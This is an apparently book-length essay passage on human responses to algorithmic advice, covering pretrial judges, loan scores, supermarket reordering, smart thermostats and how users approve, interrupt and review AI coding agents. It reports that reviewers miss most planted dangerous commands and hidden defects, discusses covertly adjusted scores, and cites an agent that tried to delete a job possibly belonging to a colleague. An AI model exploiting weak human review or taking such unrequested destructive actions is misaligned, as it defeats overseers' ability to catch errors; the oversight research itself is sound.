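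| What the algorithm provides | Wrong decisions, no fear of blame | Wrong decisions, never rejects "jail" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% |
| "Jail" for half of defendants, "release" for the rest | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| "Jail" or "release", in the best proportions for this judge | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| "Jail", "release" or "don't know", in the best proportions | 8.3% | 10% |

For the fearful judge, the algorithm should recommend jail for only a third of defendants, or a fifth if "don't know" is also an option. Adding "don't know" helps both judges because three messages carry more information than two. It helps the fearful judge more because it also leaves more cases in which nothing discourages release.

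A judge who never rejected either recommendation would be wrong 25 per cent of the time, no better than without an algorithm. If such a judge also had much better information than the algorithm, any recommendation would make decisions worse.

When the algorithm would otherwise show a full risk score, withholding it always removes information, so it can harm but never help the decisions of a judge who doesn't fear blame. It can still help a fearful judge in borderline cases. A score just above the threshold barely favours jail, but the judge may treat it as a recommendation to jail and fear being blamed for ignoring it. Withholding the score helps only if the judge also regards its absence as neutral. If the system withheld mostly high scores, judges would soon take a missing score as a warning.

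Pressure to follow advice can help designers when the person's costs differ from theirs. Omar, the insurance clerk, flags a draft only when the probability of a fault is above 0.6, while the designers' threshold is 0.1. If missing a fault after an alarm cost him 27 instead of 2, he would adopt their threshold in those cases. But Ruth's threshold already matches the designers'. The same increase of 25 would lower hers to about 0.03, and she would flag far too many sound drafts.

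### Advice that allows for what the person knows

A designer can plan for the person's response without hiding anything. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants, with a chance of a bonus for a correct decision. They knew each applicant's role, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineers were good hires, but applicants in the other roles were much less certain to be. Participants could see how good the applicants were in each combination of role and type, and which types the algorithm recommended.

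The predictive algorithm recommended whatever was best for each personality type as a whole. It favoured one type largely because of the engineers in it. The complementary algorithm left engineers out of the calculation, on the assumption that people would hire them anyway, and advised against hiring that type. Two further versions gave no recommendation for some types.

| Advice | Correct decisions |
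|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Predictive, withheld for some types | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary, withheld for some types | 80.1% |

The best rule for an algorithm that decides alone was therefore not the best advice. Withholding improved the predictive advice, but the difference it made to the complementary advice was small and could be due to chance. In theory, the version in the last row should have led to only one mistake in 25, but people did much worse, perhaps because the rule was harder to follow. The experiment also gave participants and designers the same aim and a complete table of the facts, which employers rarely have.

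### Whether to correct a biased decision maker

Steering is easiest to defend when the person's bias harms others. In another of Xu and Dean's examples, a pretrial judge treats women more leniently than men with the same recommendation. If a man and a woman should both get a decision of 0.4, the system can show 0.64 for him and 0.27 for her so that the judge treats them equally. If a court knew about the bias and kept showing honest scores, men would continue to be treated more harshly.

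The obvious objection is that the scores are false. A manager who takes 0.94 as the probability of repayment may use it for other purposes, such as estimating the bank's losses. He may also discover that the score is false, because about one in five of these applicants will default, while the score implies one in 17. He would then have good reason to distrust every score.

Steering is defensible if the manager wants to read the odds correctly. The system could recommend terms instead of stating a probability, and he could agree to the adjustment in advance, much as people agree to wear glasses. But if he wants different decisions from the ones the system steers him toward, he would undo the adjustment as soon as he knew about it. Steering him then depends on hiding the adjustment from him while he remains answerable for the result, a danger that Xu and Dean call "accountability laundering".

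Steering can also override relevant knowledge that the person has and the system lacks. A manager may mark down every high score because he has heard that the town's largest employer is about to close. A system without that news would treat his caution as a misreading of the odds and correct for it. Xu and Dean suggest asking the person for such information, or trying to separate it from bias, which they admit is difficult.

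A correction based on the manager's average behaviour still lets him use private information about an individual applicant. If he would otherwise treat a score of 0.94 as odds of 4 to 1, information that makes him halve the odds will lead him to treat it as 2 to 1. Private information may not be worth much, since Angelova and colleagues found that most judges' overrides were no better than random. But a tenth of the judges in that study did at least as well as the algorithm when they overrode it, so applying the same correction to everyone could make those judges' decisions worse.

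The hardest objection to answer is that the system's objective may be wrong. In the loan example, the ideal decision is the one that maximises the company's profit, and a manager who departs from it may be protecting borrowers from debts they can't afford. A defender of the adjusted recommendations can fairly reply that managers' own aims are sometimes worse, such as favouring applicants of their own race, and that a written objective is easier to inspect than a manager's habits. But that is an argument for publishing the objective and the adjustments, and a manager who disagreed with them could then undo the adjustments.

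A company can't tell from past decisions whether a manager misreads 0.8 as 0.67 or reads it correctly but prefers to be cautious. Both kinds of manager would make the same decisions, so the system would learn the same function and show both of them 0.94. The company could instead show them that applicants like this one repay four times out of five. That would give the manager who had misread the odds a reason to change his decisions, but the company would still have to argue with the cautious one about how much risk to take.

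## Overrides in supermarkets and homes

The loan manager's past decisions couldn't show whether he misread the odds or preferred to be cautious. Supermarkets and homes provide more evidence, because stock records and energy meters show what happened after someone overrode the system.

### Orders moved to quieter days

Many supermarket chains use software that forecasts sales and proposes an order for each product, which the store manager can change. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, examined these changes in five stores of one chain. They had orders, deliveries and till records for 19,417 item–store combinations (a product sold in all five stores counts five times). The managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones, so some goods arrived earlier than the software had proposed.

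An invented example shows why a manager's override might be sensible. Suppose the software proposes 40 cases for Wednesday and 100 for Friday, and the staff can shelve 70 in a normal shift. Each case above 70 costs €0.40 in overtime, and storing a case costs €0.05 a day. If the manager moves 30 cases from Friday to Wednesday, the store pays €3 more for storage and €12 less for overtime. Under a cost function that includes only storage, the change would appear as a €3 loss.

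Van Donselaar and colleagues found that five product characteristics helped explain how far the managers moved orders: case size relative to average sales, available shelf space, the variety of similar products, the uncertainty of demand, and how far sales strayed from their expected seasonal pattern. General distrust of the software wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. The researchers concluded that the managers were probably allowing for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves, both of which the software ignored. In their 2007 working paper, they wrote that the results suggest managers "add value".

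They also suggested improving the software by having it learn from the managers' changes and adjust its proposals accordingly. The adjusted orders spread the work more evenly than the managers' own orders did, with similar average stock. The method draws on an older idea in management theory that experienced managers respond to the right things on average, but do so erratically. A formula fitted to their past decisions keeps the average response and removes much of the inconsistency.

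The records can't show whether the managers had the chain's costs in mind or their own. A manager who wants to save the chain overtime might place the same orders as one who wants an easier Friday, and software trained on those orders would serve either aim. Average stock stayed about the same under the new method, so the chain probably wouldn't lose much even if the managers wanted easier Fridays.

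### Ordering less after running out

In a later study, *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä looked at people who ordered less than the software proposed. The study covers 20,787 decisions about 472 packaged meats and chilled ready meals in three stores of an upmarket European chain. One employee in each store handled each product group. They earned a fixed salary and a bonus based on the store's annual profit, so their pay gave them little reason to work against the chain's interests.

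Some of the employees' cuts may have reflected local knowledge. They were more likely to cut an order that had to cover an unusually hot day, though this effect was weaker once the researchers added data from two more stores. Other cuts are harder to defend. Employees cut 20.7 per cent of the software's proposals for products that had run out in the previous week, compared with 14.6 per cent for products that had not. Most of that gap disappears after allowing for other differences, such as the size of the proposal, but a cut was still 1.9 percentage points more likely after a recent stockout (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 3.7).

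Özdemir and Tenhiälä attribute this to sales records, which miss any demand after a product runs out. Suppose a store could sell ten lasagnes a day but has only six, which are gone by mid-afternoon. The till records the six sales but not the four customers who found none. Software can estimate the missing sales from how fast the lasagnes sold before they ran out, and so propose ordering ten. An employee who mistakes the six sales for the total demand will cut the order to six, and the store will run out again.

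Stockouts were common after such cuts. In the main statistical model, the risk of a stockout after a cut was 37 per cent if the product had recently run out and 15 per cent if it hadn't. The cut doesn't account for all of that difference, since some products are hard to keep in stock. In a second model, reported in the study's online supplement, a recent stockout raised the risk by 22.2 percentage points when the employee cut the proposal and by 6.5 points when the employee accepted it.

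The explanation rests on indirect evidence, because nobody asked the employees what they were thinking. In its favour, a stockout in only the last day or two did not make cuts significantly more likely, perhaps because the employee still remembered the empty shelf. The result also held when the researchers accounted for attempts to spread the workload or move orders to another day. But a proposal that was large compared with the past week's orders was a stronger predictor of cuts, which suggests that employees often stuck too closely to a familiar number, whether or not the product had run out.

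Özdemir and Tenhiälä then simulated three rules for blocking cuts, using data from two other stores a year later. Employees there had made 842 cuts, averaging eight units each, and 154 led to a stockout.

| Cuts the software would block | Number blocked | Of these, followed by a stockout | Change in profit | Change in holding costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 | +0.60% | +4.10% |
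| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Made within a week of a stockout | 128 | 51 | +1.05% | +1.02% |

A unit's profit was on average 4.14 times its estimated holding cost. At that ratio, blocking the cuts made soon after a stockout would bring in about four times what it cost, blocking large cuts would bring in about one and a half times what it cost, and blocking small cuts would lose money. The circumstances of an override were therefore a better guide to its quality than its size was.

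Even the best rule would have blocked 77 cuts that did no harm. The simulation also counts every stockout after a cut as preventable by the rule, although some would have happened anyway, and it ignores customers who would have bought a similar product instead. A milder remedy is to warn the employee, as Özdemir and Tenhiälä suggest, or to accept any order within a set range.

They adopt a distinction between "information deviations", which draw on information the software lacks, and "complexity deviations", which come from misunderstanding its advice. The managers who moved orders to quieter days fit neither group well. They may have had no special knowledge of demand and understood the proposals, but the software was minimising the wrong cost.

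In a field experiment, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it had not recommended. The paper attributes this behaviour to bias, though some managers who order early may want less to unpack on Friday. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) describe how unrestricted overrides in restocking vending machines let in bias and noise, while a ban on overrides can exclude useful private information.

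### Smart thermostats in California

In homes, discomfort is the most obvious cost missing from the system's objective. Forecasts of a smart thermostat's energy savings typically assume that the household programs it to save energy and then leaves it alone. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) tested those forecasts in two randomised experiments, with 815 households in Northern California and 564 in Central California.

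Half of the households were offered a free smart thermostat with professional installation, and the rest kept their old one. About 73 per cent of the first group had the new device installed. The researchers compared the groups over 18 months, using more than 16 million hourly electricity readings and almost 700,000 daily gas readings. They scaled up the difference between the groups to allow for households that were offered the device but never had it installed. The table gives their most detailed estimates for both experiments together, with confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

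| | Average use without the device | Estimated effect (standard error) | Effect as a share of use | 95% confidence interval | Engineering forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (kWh per hour) | 1.140 | −0.001 (0.022) | −0.1% | −3.9% to +3.7% | −1.3% |
| Gas (therms per day) | 1.298 | +0.022 (0.026) | +1.7% | −2.2% to +5.6% | −4.0% |

The engineering forecasts in the table come from manuals that Californian energy providers use to justify subsidies. The gas forecast is clearly too optimistic. Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed estimate also rules out the electricity forecast, but the standard error is too large for that, since a saving of 1.3 per cent lies well inside the confidence interval. Manufacturers advertised savings of 10 to 23 per cent, but only on heating and cooling, so those figures aren't directly comparable.

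Brandon and colleagues examined almost four million thermostat events from 372 homes to find out what went wrong. Most households had programmed a schedule on the day of installation, and the schedules were reasonably thrifty, with average settings of 64 degrees Fahrenheit for heating and 79 for cooling. But households overrode them 1.7 times a day on average, usually towards more heating in winter and more cooling in summer. Unlike the system in the office temperature game, the thermostat didn't counteract overrides, so each one took full effect. The new device also made overriding easier, since people could warm the house from bed with a phone.

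This could plausibly explain the missing savings, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the savings were missing. Homes that scheduled more temperature changes than the median used about 8 per cent less gas than the control group, which is in line with some forecasts. As Brandon and colleagues warn, this comparison isn't causal, because a household that programs its thermostat carefully may be careful with energy anyway.

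The comparison by overrides supports their case less. Households that overrode less often than the median used about as much gas as those that overrode more often, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Only the tenth of households with the most overrides used notably more gas than the control group, about 32 per cent more. The overrides may have caused the difference, but a new baby or an illness in the family could lead to both more overrides and more heating.

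The researchers also couldn't see how the control group used its old thermostats. Some engineering forecasts compare a well-programmed smart thermostat with an old one that stays at the same temperature all day. If people with old thermostats already turn the heating down when they go out, these forecasts will overestimate the savings even if nobody overrides the new device.

Some of the overrides weren't really disagreements either, because the households had planned on making them. A few households scheduled about 55 degrees every morning, which effectively turned the heating off, and then raised the temperature at a different time each afternoon or evening. Brandon and colleagues think these people left home at the same time each day but came back at varying times.

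### An automatic setting in Ontario

In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) studied Canadian households that already had an Ecobee smart thermostat. Most households in Ontario pay more for electricity at busy times, which are 11 am to 5 pm on summer weekdays. In 2019 Ecobee introduced a feature that cools the home before the expensive hours, then raises the target temperature by 1 to 4 degrees Fahrenheit during them. A slider lets the household choose how strongly the feature acts, and its lowest setting turns the feature off.

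Ecobee sent randomly chosen customers an email, and in some cases a phone notification, encouraging them to sign up. The analysis covers 1,319 encouraged households and 814 others. About 80 per cent of the encouraged households enrolled in the wider software package, but only 367 (28 per cent) entered the electricity supplier and price plan details that the feature needed. The main estimates therefore apply to households that will activate such a feature when prompted, not to everyone with a thermostat.

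In those households, the feature raised the target temperature by an average of 1.7 degrees during the expensive hours. Air conditioners ran for 7.3 fewer minutes per hour (standard error 1.2), a cut of 88 per cent compared with the control group. The estimated saving over a whole day was 1.6 to 2.2 kWh, or 22 to 29 Canadian cents.

Blonz and colleagues measured discomfort as the gap between the actual temperature and the household's usual setting for that hour and weekday in July, counting only hours in which a sensor detected movement. Discomfort rose by 0.2 degrees in the expensive hours. The increase came from the third of households most often at home, where it averaged about 0.5 degrees between 7 am and 7 pm. Blonz and colleagues call the result a "win-win" for the other two thirds, though they acknowledge that it follows partly from the measure, which is zero in an empty house.

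People overrode their thermostats during the expensive hours on only about 5 per cent of summer days. During an override, the target temperature was no higher than in comparable control homes, and the estimated saving fell from 7.3 minutes an hour to 0.8. The 0.8 estimate has a standard error of 5.4, so it shows only roughly how much of the saving was lost. Few households gave up on the feature. Of the 1,151 enrolled, 76 later moved the slider to its lowest setting, and about 100 others had chosen that setting at the start.

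### Why both thermostat results can be right

The two thermostat studies tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether people undo the software's savings. The Californian experiments replaced an old thermostat with a new one, and over 90 per cent of the households paid a price that depended on how much energy they used, not on the time of day. The Ontario experiment added one automatic feature in homes that had owned a smart thermostat for at least a year and already faced higher prices at busy times.

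The results are also closer than they look. The Ontario feature operated on about 93 weekdays that summer, so its saving averaged over a whole year is roughly 0.02 kWh per hour. The Californian confidence interval includes savings of up to 0.044 kWh per hour, so those experiments don't rule out an effect as large as the one in Ontario.

There is some evidence from California that the new thermostat saved electricity at busy times. On 18 days when the energy company asked customers to use less electricity, homes with the thermostat used 4.2 per cent less than the control group between 2 pm and 7 pm. But the thermostats had no significant effect when the grid operator issued its own alerts, and Brandon and colleagues could not explain the difference.

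The Californian and Ontario override figures are not directly comparable. The Californian average of 1.7 a day includes overrides at any hour. Blonz and colleagues counted only overrides that began between 11 am and 5 pm, and left out days when the thermostat was already on a manual setting at 10 am. Before the experiment, the Ontario thermostats were on a manual setting for about 20 minutes of an average daytime hour, so people there probably overrode their own schedules a good deal more than the 5 per cent figure suggests. The estimated saving is unaffected because it already includes the effect of every manual change.

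Another difference is that people in California had to choose a thrifty schedule and stick to it when they felt cold, while in Ontario the software made a small change when many people were out, and only those who disliked it had to act. Inertia may explain part of the success in Ontario, since 72 per cent of households never moved the slider from its initial setting. Blonz and colleagues reply that people knew how to override the software, as 1,649 of the 2,133 households had done so at least once.

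### What an override can reveal

An override alone doesn't show whether the person or the system was mistaken. The thermostat experiments don't settle this, because they randomly assigned the new thermostat in California and the automatic feature in Ontario, but not the overrides. They can therefore identify the effects of the thermostat and the feature, but people chose when to override. People override more on hot days, for example, when air conditioners would run longer anyway.

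The motive is even harder to identify, as it was with the loan manager. Someone who turns up the cooling at 3 pm may think the comfort is worth the higher price, or may not know that the price is higher.

To test people's motives, a company could change one thing at a time and watch who responds, as the insurer could with its clerks. None of these studies made such changes for that purpose, but the supermarket and thermostat cases suggest some possibilities.

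| What the company changes | Overrides that should become rarer | Overrides that should continue |
|---|---|---|
| Shows estimated lost sales next to recorded sales | Cuts by employees who took sales for demand | Cuts by employees who have heard that demand will fall |
| Adds handling costs to the ordering software's objective | Early orders that save the chain overtime | Early orders by managers who distrust the forecast |
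| Displays the current electricity price on the thermostat | Extra cooling by people who thought it was cheap | Extra cooling by people who knew the price and wanted the comfort |

Whether an override was a mistake still depends on which costs count. If the only aim is to save energy, the Californian thermostats achieved little or nothing. But a household that gets a more comfortable home for the same bill may be satisfied, and Brandon and colleagues suggest that people may value the devices for reasons other than savings. Their data can't show whether comfort improved, because the old thermostats didn't record the temperature.

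The Ontario data do include comfort. Blonz and colleagues calculate that people who were often at home saved 37 to 57 cents per day for each degree of comfort they gave up. If they knowingly accepted the feature's trade-off, a degree was worth no more than that to them, but some may never have noticed that the house was half a degree warmer.

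## How users of AI agents approve and interrupt them

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, and it can ask its user for a decision at almost any of them. By contrast, the supermarket software proposed one order per product, and the Ontario thermostat made one small change on a summer weekday. Most of the evidence on how people respond to agents' requests comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

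### What a permission prompt costs

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands. Before an action that could do damage, it can show the proposed command in a permission prompt and wait for the user to approve or reject it. The user can also exempt a kind of command from these prompts, or turn them all off by switching to full auto-approval. She can still interrupt the agent while it works.

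Every approval prompt takes attention away from the user's task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. A wrong approval may also harm someone other than the user. Anthropic, which makes and sells the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A user asked the agent to cancel a job on a shared computer system, and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

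Suppose one approval prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful command, and reading each prompt carefully takes 20 seconds and always reveals the harm. Reading all 1,000 takes about five and a half hours. If the harmful command would make the user lose two hours of work and her colleagues ten, reading the prompts is worthwhile for the team but not for her, so she may approve them unread even if she is neither tired nor careless.

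Reading a prompt helps even less if it doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems that agents caused with files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. Auto-approval played a part in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Every report involved a problem, so these numbers don't measure how often auto-approval causes trouble.

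### Why approvals and interruptions can rise together

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have had. At the time, the product asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 used it in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in around 9 per cent of turns, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions.

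The two trends are compatible because a user who approves each action can reject a bad one when asked, while a user who isn't asked for approval has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Anthropic describes this as a change in supervision, from approving steps to watching and stepping in.

That change probably doesn't account for the whole rise. Suppose interruptions depended only on whether the prompts were on, and all sessions had the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5 to 9 per cent as auto-approval rose from 20 to 40 per cent, users would have to interrupt 1 per cent of turns with prompts and 21 per cent without. A gap that wide is possible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

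Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Other users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

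Comparing users by experience can't show that experience changed them. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start, while people who disliked the agent may have left before their fiftieth session. Some of the trend may also come from users discovering the auto-approve setting. Following the same people from their first session would separate these explanations better.

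The number of sessions is also a poor measure of skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to rate how well users seemed to understand the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with five for a novice. Sessions with at least intermediate expertise also ended in verified success about twice as often as novice sessions. Long stretches of unsupervised work can therefore result from a precise instruction or from the user's lack of interest in the details.

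### What an approval rate of 97 per cent can show

In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace Claude Code's permission prompts with an automatic check as the default on most of its individual and team plans. The check allows actions it classes as safe and blocks the rest. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97 per cent of permission prompts; an earlier company figure was 93 per cent. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex because of approval fatigue, meaning that they stop paying close attention after approving many prompts. The company had an interest in this reading, since it sells the product and was explaining why it had replaced the prompts.

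Suppose a user is asked to approve 1,000 commands, 10 of which are harmful, and rejects 3 per cent of them. Her 30 rejections could include all 10 harmful commands or none of them. A perfect reviewer would reject only those 10 and approve 99 per cent, which is higher than the approval rate that worries Anthropic.

The rejection rate also depends on which commands still need approval. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. If the user in this example exempts 900 routine commands and still rejects the same 30 of the remaining 100, her rejection rate rises from 3 to 30 per cent, although she is as careful as before.

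Anthropic contrasts the prompts with the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, so they don't approve everything put in front of them. But a user can reject a safe plan because she wants something different, so we should expect even someone who reads every prompt to reject plans more often than prompts.

Interviews give better evidence of approval fatigue. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A company would be wrong to interpret their repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust.

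### Testers against an automatic check

Anthropic also tested people with planted commands, much as the insurer could test its clerks with planted drafts. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

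The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

This is much stronger evidence of poor review than the 97 per cent figure, but the testers were working in a test environment, where a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. A developer with access to her own company's customer database has far more reason to read the prompt, and would probably catch more than 13.6 per cent of bad commands. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

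Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce such a drop, but the people who reach 50 prompts may be those who click fastest. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing of the commands at random.

The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only, so if the safety systems flagged more trivial incidents in one group, its percentage would be lower even with the same amount of serious harm.

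How much the automatic check helps a user depends on what it replaces. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It is a clear improvement for someone who had turned the prompts off, which users had done in a quarter of interactive sessions. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### How developers supervise agents

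Supervision involves more than prompts and interruptions. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) identified four kinds of oversight work from interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

| Kind of work | Example | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Listing things the agent must never delete | Developers felt they had little control over how the agent worked |
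| Planning with the agent | Revising its plan, or writing the crucial lines of code first | They couldn't tell how much detail it needed |
| Monitoring during the work | Skimming its log, or stopping it | Its explanations were sometimes confidently wrong |
| Review afterwards | Reading the changed code and running tests | They had to review the code again after every correction |

These developers rarely monitored an agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They put more effort into planning, since changing a design beforehand is easier than changing the code later. This may help explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans.

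The developers took shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed summaries. They also focused on the code, which won't necessarily show that the agent deleted something elsewhere while working. In a separate study, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited the agent's actions. The same paper proposes the untested hypothesis that developers who watch and interrupt an agent review its approval requests less closely.

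The interviewed developers checked an agent's code more closely for some tasks than for others. One was "okay with letting the agent just run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. How well developers could check the code also depended on their skill. A developer who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier used an agent to write a feature in it and read every line, but could judge only that the lines "looked legit".

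Interviews can't show how many mistakes such reviews miss. The developers were also describing mid-2025 agents and mostly small tasks, so monitoring may matter more now that agents can work for hours.

### Checking without finding the defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured what reviewers miss. They gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two others, and passed those tests but contained a hidden defect in the remaining two.

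One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how far participants got in the 71 hidden-defect tasks with usable results.

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
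| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. Most of the failures therefore came from people who had checked something. In 23 tasks they made only a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its own code, and in five they had a result on the screen that revealed the defect but didn't understand what it meant.

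Participants' confidence didn't reliably show whether they had caught the defect either. Those who missed it rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 tasks. The amount of typing and mouse movement didn't distinguish those who succeeded from those who failed. People who fixed the defect spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who didn't fix it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took almost twice as long, but some of that time must have gone on the repair. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks and messages could easily misrank its reviewers.

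Programmers with more Python skill fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is another reason not to treat a large number of sessions as a sign of good supervision. Success rates varied even more between tasks than between people, from 8 to 75 per cent.

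Detection also varied with what participants had recently seen. They fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so it remains a guess that one success is enough to make people less vigilant.

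These rates may not carry over to ordinary work. Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than they would with a reliable agent. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort.

### What a better interface can change

One way to improve permission prompts is to show fewer of them and make each more informative. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that the prompt show whether the user could undo the action. In the February study, an AI model judged only 0.8 per cent of actions by agents on Anthropic's models to be irreversible. At that rate, if the user who faced 1,000 prompts were asked only about irreversible actions, she would see eight, and reading them carefully would take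 under three minutes instead of five and a half hours. She would still need a way to notice and undo the reversible mistakes.

Better displays don't necessarily lead to better judgements. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned display for an agent that finds information on the web. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people used both this display and the ordinary one to judge whether the agent's answers were correct.

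| | Ordinary display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few people, the differences in accuracy and time could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the rise in misplaced confidence is only slightly stronger, but the rise is a plausible side effect of a list with green ticks next to requirements the agent had not met.

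"Correct" also meant different things to different users. In an earlier study with the same agent, one participant noticed that it had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was enough. In another task, an aquarium's ticket prices turned out to change daily, and three participants wanted to base the calculation on different prices, such as the average, the highest or the weekend price. Approval from one of them would be weak evidence that the others would accept the same answer.

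Disagreement of this kind was a lasting problem in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. Each week the tutors read at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. Because they reviewed the conversations after the fact, their comments could affect only later ones.

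The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't see whether their comments had any effect. In the ninth week, Faas and colleagues introduced six changes, with mixed success. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read and a page where they could share interesting ones with each other. They could also message students, but one tutor used these messages to correct the assistant, apparently as a more direct way to be heard. The researchers revised the assistant's instructions once based on the tutors' comments, but the tutors still doubted that their work mattered.

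The tutors also lacked a common standard. One realised they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but that the teaching team or the provider has to decide how the assistant should behave. The revised instructions called for short explanations and hints that gave away less. A tutor who thought struggling students needed fuller hints could keep writing comments but had no setting to change.

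## Letting the person choose within limits

A designer can give people more control than the statistics tutors had by deciding what the system must guarantee, such as a steady power supply or a car that stays on the road, and leaving everything else to them. The designer then doesn't need to know why they choose as they do.

### Weak control

Inoue and Gupta call their version "weak" control. Suppose a grid operator wants ten homes to cut their power use by 20 kilowatts in total. The controller and the households repeat three steps:

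1. The controller computes a single action, here a cut of 2 kilowatts per home.
2. It expands that action into a set. With a margin of 20 per cent, each home may cut anything from 1.6 to 2.4 kilowatts.
3. Each household picks a value from the set for its own private reasons, and the controller observes the choice.

The danger is that the controller and the households start chasing each other. If every household picks 1.6, the total is only 16 kilowatts. An ordinary controller would respond to the shortfall by asking for more, the households would respond to that, and demand might begin to swing. Inoue and Gupta prevent this with the rule

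*v* = *K*(*r* − *y* + *P*(*u*))

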